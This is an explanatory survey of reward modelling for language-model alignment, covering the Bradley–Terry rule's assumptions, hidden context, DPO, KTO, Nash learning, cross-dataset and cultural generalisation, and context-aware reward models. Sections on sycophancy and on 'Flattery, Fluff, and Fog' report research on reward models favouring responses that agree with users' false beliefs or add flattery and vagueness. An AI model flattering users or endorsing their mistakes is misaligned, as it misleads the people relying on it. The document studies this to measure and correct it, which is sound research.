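*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the standard method into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then collect raters' choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the version this stage starts from.

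Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. If a rater chose y⁺ over y⁻, the Bradley–Terry rule gives that choice the probability

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function. As in other maximum-likelihood reward inference, the best-fitting scores make the recorded choices most likely, so they minimise the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. The result is the standard loss, as given by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*:

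L = −average of ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the total loss before averaging. A pair adds 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore changes the network most on pairs where it scores the rejected response higher.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model but keeps the rule. If the penalty has strength τ, the ideal language model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ), where π_ref is the response's probability under the reference model. Solving for the score gives

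r(x, y) = τ ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in the difference between two scores. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the loss above, using the log-ratio as the score.

The rule was originally a way to rank players who meet many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast this with reward modelling in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. A public chatbot ranking they cite had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, with each model appearing in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in just one comparison, so the network has to infer its score from how raters judged similar text. Sun and colleagues prove that the scores still converge to the true ones, up to a constant, given enough comparisons. The proof assumes that raters follow the rule and that the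 true reward is sufficiently smooth.

### What the rule assumes about raters

The Bradley–Terry rule makes four assumptions:

- **One scale:** each response to a prompt has a single score, whichever response it appears beside.
- **Transitivity:** if most raters prefer A to B and B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C.
- **One population:** all raters share the same underlying scores and disagree only by chance.
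- **Noise that depends only on the score gap:** raters are equally reliable on any two pairs with the same gap.

Sun and colleagues derive the rule from a random utility model in which the noise is each rater's personal bias towards a response. The rule follows if the difference between a rater's biases towards the two responses in a pair has the same logistic distribution for every pair.

The assumption about noise can fail when some flaws are harder to notice than others. Suppose a correct answer is 2 units better than a flawed one. If the flaw is obvious and raters have β = 1, they choose the correct answer 88% of the time. If the flaw is equally serious but hard to spot, and β falls to 0.25, they choose it 62% of the time. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for both pairs then assigns the second a gap of only 0.5, as if the hidden flaw were a quarter as bad. The error matters because β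 differs between pairs; it would be harmless if it were the same for every choice.

### A cycle and a narrow majority

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi note that such cycles can occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, A might be clearer than B, B more complete than C, and C more accurate than A.

A developer who has data on only the first two pairs can fit both exactly, but the model then predicts, as in the earlier example with gambles, that raters prefer A to C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Adding equally many comparisons of the third pair does not help, because the best fit then gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A larger network would make the same errors, because they come from the Bradley–Terry rule.

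A cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 67% prefer C to A. But consistent raters cannot produce a cycle in which each majority is 70%. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three preferences, so the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200%, and three 70% majorities add up to 210%. Some raters must therefore judge a response differently depending on what they compare it with.

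The rule can also go wrong with just two responses. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A by 1 unit, 49% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone picks the response they prefer. The data show only that A won 51% of the comparisons, so the model scores A higher, by ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. Average utility favours B by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1 = 4.39. (This average assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's, which is itself open to dispute.)

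The result depends on raters making few mistakes. If raters instead follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, those who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always choose B. B then wins 63% of the comparisons and ranks first. In this example, the strength of people's preferences affects the data only through their errors. A ranks first again once its supporters choose it more than about 98% of the time. More careful raters can therefore make the reward model a worse guide to average utility.

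### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they applied or a lapse in judgement. In one of its examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This helps the majority slightly but badly harms the students who need the money.

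Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. This is the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the others, and it takes its name from a voting rule that works the same way. The result follows from the loss. At its minimum, a small change in the score of response a makes no difference, which requires

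Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a over b)

The left side is the sum of the predicted shares of raters who prefer a to each of the other responses, and the right side is the sum of the actual shares. Raising r(a) always raises the left side, so a response with a higher actual total must have a higher score.

The Borda count depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose the 51/49 dataset also includes a third response, C. The 51% rank the responses A, B, C, and the 49% rank them B, C, A.

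| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B now ranks first, and the fitted scores imply that 67% of raters prefer B to A, although 51% still prefer A. So when raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry rule, including a third response in the training data can reverse the order of the other two, even though the rule itself satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

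Raters can exploit this. If the 51% falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 49% and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

The model still generally ranks responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every response. But no method can guarantee that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If the 49% in the two-response example preferred B by only 0.1 units, they would give the same answers, but average utility would favour A by 0.46.

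### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the network outputs a range of possible utilities for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the model's inputs affects how people judge the response. More data would not necessarily narrow it. One simplification is that both versions treat the two utilities as independent, although the same rater judges both responses.

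*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that a model that gives each response a distribution of scores reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule only under particular assumptions about those distributions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested their method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. At 0.8 and above, its utility is either twice its number or zero, with equal probability, so its average utility still equals its number. An option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons, while the option at 1 wins only 55%, so the Borda count ranks the option just below 0.8 higher. The standard model's scores followed the Borda count rather than average utility. Distributional learning correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

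The researchers then used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of its pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. The first column of results shows how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The second shows how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

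| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ordinary score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
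| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of a response's distribution instead of its centre. Without it, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model, so the improvement came from how the researchers used the distributions. A cautious score also penalizes harmless responses that divide raters for other reasons. The researchers tested only how the reward models scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot on those scores.

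The method did detect the mixture of questions. In the mean-and-variance version, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on helpfulness data alone and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both.

### A prediction with the wrong sign

Misspecification can also make it hard to predict which responses a reward model will favour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study when reward models favour responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it. They measure raters' bias by the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry rule, this average equals the average score of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting responses.

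The counterexample has two agreeing responses, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. The language model produces a 10% of the time, b 50%, c 30% and d 10%. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time, which forms a cycle. The fitted reward model gives the agreeing responses an average score 0.066 lower than the correcting ones, even though the average log-odds of +0.316 favour agreement.

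The positive figure comes from the comparison of b with d, which has log-odds of 3.89. The fitted scores imply that raters prefer b to d only 58% of the time, because b's score also has to fit its losses to c. If we count choices, weighted by how often the language model produces each response, raters pick the agreeing response in about 48% of the mixed pairs, so the reward model matches the majority. The example shows only that the log-odds can mispredict the reward gap.

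Shapira and colleagues also give a condition under which the sign is safe. If the actual and predicted probabilities for the mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the average prediction error is ε, a positive bias guarantees a positive reward gap when it exceeds

ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

If the probabilities are between 20% and 80% and the average error is 3 percentage points, the bias must exceed 0.19, the log-odds of a 55% preference for agreement. If the probabilities range from 2% to 98% with the same average error, the threshold rises to 1.53, the log-odds of an 82% preference.

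Whether responses that agree with a user's mistake score higher or lower on average matters because optimisation can amplify the difference. In tests with public reward models, agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Some of the score difference may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two kinds of response.

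### What pairwise answers reveal about raters

Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. One comparison per rater therefore cannot distinguish a population split between opposite tastes from an indifferent one. Full rankings would distinguish them, because everyone in the split population puts B in the middle.

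Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this limit is general. Pairwise comparisons cannot identify raters' underlying preferences, even with infinitely many raters, if each supplies only finite data. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete. They also developed a version of DPO that sorts raters into types, trains a language model for each type, and combines the models to limit the worst loss to any type. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead treats the groups' preferences as separate goals and looks for policies where no change would help one group without hurting another.

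Collecting more than one answer from each person also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical learning methods cannot use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much preferences vary between raters, but that pairs of answers from the same person make this possible. In the example, everyone who prefers A to B in the first population also prefers B to C, but only half do in the second.

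*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether raters disagree because of lasting differences between them, because they are forced to choose when they have no clear preference, or for both reasons. Allowing ties would help separate these explanations, but adding more forced choices would not.

### Building prospect theory into the loss

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, replaces the Bradley–Terry rule with a loss based on prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Raters label individual responses as good or bad instead of comparing two. Raheja and Pochhi give the loss in outline:

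L = average over good responses of w·ℓ₊ + average over bad responses of w·ℓ₋

Here w is a weight on each response. The terms ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ reward the language model for making good responses more likely and bad responses less likely, relative to the reference model. The two terms are asymmetric to reflect loss aversion, so a bad response can count for more in training than an equally clear good one.

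Labels for individual responses can capture information that comparisons miss. In the 51/49 example, the raters who slightly prefer A might call both responses good, while those who strongly prefer B call only B good. B then gets 100% good labels and A gets 51%. But this depends on how good a response must be before raters call it good. If everyone calls only their favourite good, A leads again by 51% to 49%.

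KTO is still a hand-specified model. The 1992 estimates of loss aversion came from people's choices between monetary gambles, so a developer who uses KTO is assuming that the same asymmetry also applies to people's judgements of a chatbot's responses.

### Dropping the single score

A general preference model takes both responses as input and directly predicts which one raters will prefer, much as Peterson and colleagues' context-dependent network did with gambles. Such a model can represent the 70% cycle exactly, but because it does not score each response separately, there is no highest-scoring response to train the language model toward.

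Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues in 2023, instead treats training as a game between two language models, each trying to produce the response that raters prefer. The solution is a policy π* that no other policy beats more than half the time:

P(π* over π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π

In the cycle, π* gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Against a rival that always gives A, π* wins 50% of the time when it gives A (counting a tie as half a win), 30% when it gives B and 70% when it gives C, for an average of 50%. The Bradley–Terry scores for the full cycle are all equal, so this mixture scores no higher than always giving A, even though always giving A loses to C 70% of the time.

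Nash learning also removes the effect of adding C to the 51/49 example. A beats each of the other responses 51% of the time, so the Nash solution is always to give A, however often C appears in the data. But this still favours the 51% regardless of how strongly the other 49% feel, because a general preference model can represent cycles but can't supply the missing information about the strength of preferences.

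### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry rule by arguing that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly but doesn't need to predict probabilities accurately. If a developer generates 500 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, only the order of the scores matters. They call this requirement order consistency. They assume that raters are more likely to choose the better of two responses when the true gap between them is larger, but not that the relationship is logistic. They prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the raters' choices will also usually agree with the true order.

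This argument also supports simpler alternatives. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a response alone whether it won its comparison, and used the classifiers' output as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with six base models, the classifiers generally selected better responses than the Bradley–Terry model, though the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, particularly when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality.

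However, order consistency assumes that a true order exists. Cyclic preferences have no such order, and no single order suits everyone in a divided population. The experiments could not test these cases because they simulated the raters with an existing reward model, which supplied one consistent order, with random errors added.

In the usual training with a penalty, too, two reward models that rank responses in the same order can produce language models that behave differently. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often and τ = 1. The ideal trained model gives the better response 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if it scores 3 points higher.

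Chittepu and colleagues found that information about the strength of preferences can help a model learn the order too. Their method asks which of two preferences is stronger, for example whether A is better than B by more than C is better than D. The weaker preference's score gap then becomes a target for the stronger one to exceed:

L = −average of ln σ(gap of stronger preference − gap of weaker preference)

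Each training step treats the weaker gap as fixed, so the network cannot reduce the loss by shrinking it. The researchers built this into DPO and tested it on a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. One version predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest competing method, gaining accuracy on weak preferences but losing some on strong ones. Another version, trained on more of the strong preferences, was less accurate overall but better at estimating their strength and at generating good responses. Asking each rater which of their own preferences is stronger would still not settle the 51/49 example, because that requires comparing strength between people.

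Comparisons between the alternatives often cannot isolate the effect of the human model. In Raheja and Pochhi's classification, the standard method uses pairwise choices, the Bradley–Terry rule and new responses generated during training, while KTO uses good and bad labels, prospect theory and a fixed dataset. A difference in performance could come from any of these three differences. Their survey also reports that the standard method outperforms DPO when the preference data lack variety, even though both use the Bradley–Terry rule.

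## Reward models tested on new raters and new prompts

A reward model learns from particular people's judgments of particular responses. Developers usually test it on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. Its accuracy is often lower on other datasets, sometimes close to chance. It is hard to tell whether new prompts or new raters cause the drop, because most datasets differ in both.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

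Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied weak-to-strong training in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. In this method, a large model learns from labels supplied by a smaller one, which stands in for people who cannot reliably judge a more capable system. They trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels in half of a dataset. The teacher then relabelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained a large model on original labels.

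The experiments used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, with models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model was tested on the dataset it was trained on and, without further training, on the other two in the same category. The table shows how often the Llama models agreed with the labels in the helpfulness datasets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
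|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, Anthropic Helpful labels | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Large model, UltraFeedback labels | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |
| Teacher, HelpSteer3 labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, teacher's labels on HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |

A student's lead over its teacher on the training dataset poorly predicted its lead on other datasets. When trained on Anthropic Harmless, the Llama student beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. In contrast, the HelpSteer3 student in the table had a larger lead on UltraFeedback (4.8 points) than on HelpSteer3 (1.7 points).

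Most of the loss on new datasets came from the change of dataset rather than the teacher's mistakes. Even when trained on original labels, a large model tested on a new dataset scored 5.2 points lower, on average, than one trained on that dataset. Training on a teacher's labels instead lowered the score by only another 1.15 points.

Le and colleagues reduced this second loss by discouraging the student from changing its internal representations too much:

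loss = preference loss + λ × average squared change in the representations of the responses

The change is relative to the language model before reward training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to about 61%. Across all transfers, the extra loss from using a teacher fell to 0.23 points, but the students still scored 5.45 points below models trained on the new dataset's original labels. Even with the penalty, the corresponding Qwen student scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

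Le and colleagues caution that several things change at once when a model is trained on one of these datasets and tested on another. One is the length of the preferred responses, which average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. This is a problem shift. The labels also come from different sources. Anthropic Helpful records which of two responses a person chose, HelpSteer3 uses graded preferences from several people, and UltraFeedback uses labels from GPT-4. These differences can change the label on the same pair of responses, as in a response shift. To separate the two shifts, researchers could have one dataset's raters judge another dataset's pairs.

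The HelpSteer3 student had learned little of the preferences in Anthropic Helpful. It chose the preferred response in 54.4% of pairs, while always choosing the longer response would have been right in 59%. That rule would do worse than guessing on the three harmlessness datasets, where the preferred response is longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs.

### The same questions put to different groups

Surveys make it easier to isolate differences between people, because every group answers the same questions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from US opinion surveys. The respondents fall into 60 overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party.

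The reward model scores each possible answer to a question, and the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 turns the scores into shares. Elle compares these with the shares of a group's members who gave each answer:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of shares into the other. An alignment of 1 means the two sets of shares are identical.

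The reward models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for rankings of income groups but only 0.05 for rankings of citizens and non-citizens.

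The alignment measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a group splits 20%, 30% and 50% over three ordered answers.

| Reward model's scores | Resulting shares | Alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 0.86 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2%, 12%, 87% | 0.72 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.85 |

The first two models rank the answers identically, but the second aligns less well than a model that gives every answer the same score. Elle found that alignment depended more on the choice of reward model than on the group, which may be partly because the models score on different scales. These differences in scale could also affect how the groups rank, because a model with nearly equal scores will match a divided group better than a united one. The low rank of people with extreme views is therefore not enough to show that reward models score their preferred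 answers lower.

Elle then tried to steer the models toward a group by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question and answer about the relevant trait. The effect sizes were small, at 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, and most models aligned better without steering. In a separate test, steering made two models more likely to prefer stereotyped sentences and one less likely. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

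Reward models learn to predict people's judgements of responses, not their survey answers. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing OpenAssistant reward model on raters in seven countries. It used data from PRISM, in which people from different countries talked to language models and rated the responses. The reward model agreed with 51.6% of preferences in Mexico, 64.1% in South Africa, and 58.6% on average.

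Fine-tuning the model separately on each country's ratings raised average accuracy to 62.1%. It helped most in Mexico, where accuracy rose to 60.9%, but lowered accuracy in South Africa to 61.8%. The gains may partly reflect local preferences, but participants held their own conversations, so the prompts also differed between countries. Fine-tuning would also have adapted the model to PRISM's topics and rating format. Testing each fine-tuned model on the other countries would help separate these explanations.

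### Other languages, cultures and dialects

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, with a different language for each culture. The prompts cover customs, values, safety and idioms. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%.

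Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, had the highest average accuracy at 76.5%, ranging from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, averaged 73.0%. Questions about values were the hardest and questions about safety were the easiest.

CARB mainly tests problem shift, because local raters did not choose the winning responses. Language models wrote the winning responses from reference material about the right culture and the losing ones from mismatched material. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture, with over 80% agreement. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can identify culturally accurate responses, but not that it can predict which of two accurate responses people in that culture would prefer.

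Zhang and colleagues also tested what the scores depended on by editing responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. In some, they changed the custom described but kept the name of the culture. In others, they removed the name, translated the response or rephrased it. The best models' scores changed most when the custom changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the other edits.

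A translated test is a poor substitute for one about local customs and values. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train chatbots, then measured the chatbots' performance on cultural tasks. The reward models' scores on CARB, a benchmark about local customs and values, explained more than 60% of the variation in that performance. Their scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of a general English benchmark, explained less than 10%.

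Reward models can do much worse when the right answer is a matter of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on preferences between pieces of creative and other subjective writing in English and Chinese. Models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Models that write out a judgement did substantially better.

Dialect can change a reward model's score even when the meaning stays the same. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared paired texts in African American Language and mainstream American English. Reward models were on average 4% less accurate on the African American Language texts and often gave them lower scores. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depended on the task. Every reward model favoured one dialect on some topics and the other dialect on others, so a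 developer cannot remove the bias by adding a fixed bonus for one dialect.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a property that a reward model uses to predict preferences even though it is not what people value. Length is a common example. Raters often choose longer responses because they may contain more useful information, but a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had a language model rewrite a response to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that the general effects of rewriting would not distort the result. For each feature, they made pairs for 100 questions and asked three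 people to judge each pair.

They used two measures:

- The skew rate is the share of pairs where the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher.
- The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs where the model's choice differs from the majority of the three people.

A high skew rate is not necessarily a fault, because people may like the feature too. The four reward models tested preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed, so miscalibration (the share of pairs on which the models and people disagreed) was only 12.6%. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, so choosing at random would have matched people's judgements more often. The average across all five features was 39.4%.

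The training data explain some of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four models had been trained. Raters had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the link between the feature and people's choices was about the same in the training data as in the controlled pairs, so the models' errors are harder to trace to a simple correlation.

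The Bradley–Terry rule suggests how even a weak correlation could have a large effect. If jargon were the only thing a model could use to predict the raters' choices, it would learn a score gap of

ln(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18

A clear difference in quality would outweigh such a small gap in an ordinary comparison, but in a controlled pair, where little else differs, the model would choose the version with jargon every time. Real reward models are less consistent, but they show a similar exaggeration on the controlled pairs. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

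Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models by fine-tuning them on a mix of new pairs and ordinary comparisons. To make the new pairs, they took existing pairs where neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original choice as the preferred response.

| Feature | Miscalibration before | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Over 50% | −22.8 points |
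| Jargon | Over 50% | −17.1 points |
| Length | – | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | 40.6% | +3.8 points |
| Structure | 12.6% | +4.7 points |
| Average | 39.4% | −6.9 points |

Fine-tuning barely changed the models' scores on a general benchmark. It halved the average gap between the models' skew rates and people's, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but reduced disagreement on individual pairs by less than a fifth. The gap can shrink more than the disagreement because two judges can choose structured responses equally often but in different pairs. In the new training pairs, the feature appears only in rejected responses, so the model learns to avoid the feature but not to recognise when people welcome it. This probably explains why fine-tuning made the models worse on structure, where they had already been close to people's judgements.

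Whether a style is a flaw can also depend on the request. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models with prompts that call for different styles, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers. Two recent Skywork models averaged 68% and 70%. A correction that penalises a style on every prompt would not help here.

### What a flexible scorer learns from its sample

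Unlike prospect theory, a reward model can use raters' comparisons to learn which features matter, such as length, tone or a local custom, and how their importance varies with the prompt. But it also scores kinds of responses that no rater compared, and no theory of preference constrains those scores.

The sample of responses can limit what a reward model learns even when the sample of raters is broad. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that a language model's usual responses to a prompt are too similar to reveal much about how people's preferences differ. If every candidate response to a question about careers recommends the highest-paid job, someone who cares more about living near their family cannot express that by choosing between them, no matter how many such comparisons they make.

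The accompanying dataset, Community Alignment, instead uses responses generated to differ from one another, which makes diverse preferences easier to learn. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, so researchers can study how preferences vary between raters on the same prompt.

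## Reward models that take the person or situation as input

An ordinary reward model computes a score r(x, y) from a prompt x and a response y, so two people who type the same words get the same ranking of responses. A context-aware reward model computes r(x, y, z), where z is information about the person or the situation. The usual version keeps the Bradley–Terry rule but applies it separately in each context:

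P(y₁ over y₂ | x, z) = σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))

Suppose a technical answer to a medical question is 2 units better than a simple one for doctors and 2 units worse for patients. A model trained on equal numbers of doctors and patients, without being told which is which, gives the two answers equal scores. Distributional preference learning would show that opinions vary widely, but not which group prefers which answer. If z identifies the doctors, the model can learn both rankings.

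The developer still has to choose what goes into z. Researchers have tried written statements of what the person wants, a few of the person's earlier choices, the person's country, and a description of the scene.

### A written statement of what the person wants

Human annotators agree with each other on only about 65% of typical comparisons. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, attribute much of this to prompts that leave the user's purpose open. They split the task in two: choose a context, then judge the responses given that context. Let Δ be how much better one response is than the other, Δ̂ the model's estimate of it, c the true context and ĉ the context the model assumes. Then

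error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

In the medical example, suppose the model estimates the technical answer's advantage at 1.5 for doctors and −1.5 for patients. If a doctor is correctly identified, the model's error is 0.5. If the doctor is misidentified as a patient, the error is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5.

A more detailed context makes responses easier to judge, but it is harder to find. At the extreme, the context could name the preferred response, which would make judging trivial but require whoever wrote the context to know the answer already.

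To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about vitamins and history is better if the student is in a nutrition class, but one about sales is better if the student is in a business competition. No model can beat guessing without the context. The researchers then fine-tuned a reward model on about 34,000 examples, some of them from this dataset. The last column below shows results on a dataset that other researchers built, so it better tests how well the training transfers.

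| Model | Context is a short criterion | Context is a described scenario | Other researchers' dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Reward model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The context sometimes had no effect on a model's ratings. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate poor responses higher, then tested the models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. The original reward model still picked the response that people had preferred in 64.8% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered this only to 51.8%, whereas a model that followed the instruction would have scored well below 50%.

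Finding the context was harder than using it. On ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons, the fine-tuned model matched people's choices 77.2% of the time without any context. Agreement rose to 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, and to 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the person's choice. The 90.9% can't be read as expected performance, since the context could reveal the chosen response, but the gap suggests that a context guessed without knowing the choice helps little.

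A written context can replace the hand-made assumption that everyone who types a prompt wants the same thing. The new assumption, about what a particular person wants, is also made by hand, but that person can see and correct it.

### A few of the person's earlier choices

People rarely write down what they want, but their earlier choices give some indication. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a network a few comparisons from a new person as input and have it predict the next one without retraining. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with only the weights differing between people.

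The simplified network in the proofs first averages the person's choices, each multiplied by the difference in features between the two options. It then converts the average into a prediction using a fixed matrix learned from other people. This conversion goes wrong for new people because choices level off as preferences get stronger. If choosing A counts as +1 and B as −1, the Bradley–Terry rule gives an average choice of tanh(g/2) for a score gap of g.

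Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and each comparison varies one of them by one unit. Everyone in the training data gives each feature a weight of 1 or −1, so their average choice is 0.462 or −0.462, and the network learns to multiply it by 2.16 to recover the weight. A new person gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1. Their average choices are 0.964 and 0.462, which the network converts to weights of 2.09 and 1. It therefore predicts that they would refuse to give up three units of brevity for one of accuracy (2.09 − 3 is negative), but the person would accept (4 − 3 is positive).

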